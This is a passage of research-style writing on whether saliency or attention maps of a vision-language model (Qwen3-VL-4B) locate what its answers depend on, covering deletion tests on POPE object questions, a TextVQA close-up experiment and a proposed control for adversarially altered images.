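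A deletion test only records whether the model's answer changes, so it can be run without knowing the right answer. *AnswerMap* includes one such test, on POPE questions about whether an object is in the picture. Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 4,006 times, and the object was absent in 223 of those cases.

| Type of "yes" answer | Changed when the map's region was covered | Changed when a random region was covered |
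|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41.0% | 1.4% |
| Wrong | 69.5% | 11.2% |

The regions come from the strip method, so the result does not directly support attention maps, but it does show that a map can locate what a wrong answer depends on. When the model gave a false "yes", covering the map's region mattered six times as much as covering a random one. This is evidence against the claim in *AnswerMap* that a false "yes" depends on no particular place, because covering either region should then have mattered about equally. *AnswerMap* bases the claim on the lack of a clear peak in the map when the object is absent. The model may have mistaken a similar object for the one in the question, or inferred the object from its surroundings, as it might infer a fork from a plate.

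The wrong answers were also less stable in general, since removing a random region changed them eight times as often as the correct ones. Many probably scored only slightly higher than the alternatives, so a small disturbance could change them. Part of the 69.5% will reflect this instability.

In a related experiment, the researchers added a close-up of the region the map highlighted instead of covering that region. Of the 42 TextVQA questions the model had answered incorrectly, it answered 50% correctly with this close-up and 38% with a close-up of a random region. The difference is about five questions, so most of the benefit may have come from giving the model a second picture.

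No comparable test on attacked images seems to exist. It would need an additional control, because covering part of an attacked image removes some of the attacker's noise as well as hiding the object. Suppose someone covers the street sign in the altered photograph that both of Xu and colleagues' models read as "one way", and the answer returns to "stop". The model may have relied on the sign, as the attention map suggests, or the noise in that region may have driven the answer regardless of what object was there.

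Pasting the same region from the original photograph into the altered one would help to separate these explanations, because it would remove the noise but leave the street sign visible. If the answer stayed "one way" after this change and became "stop" only when grey covered the sign, the model would have been using the sign itself. If restoring the original pixels was enough to bring back "stop", the answer depended on the noise in that region. The attention map would then have highlighted the right place, although a viewer could not have seen the noise there.
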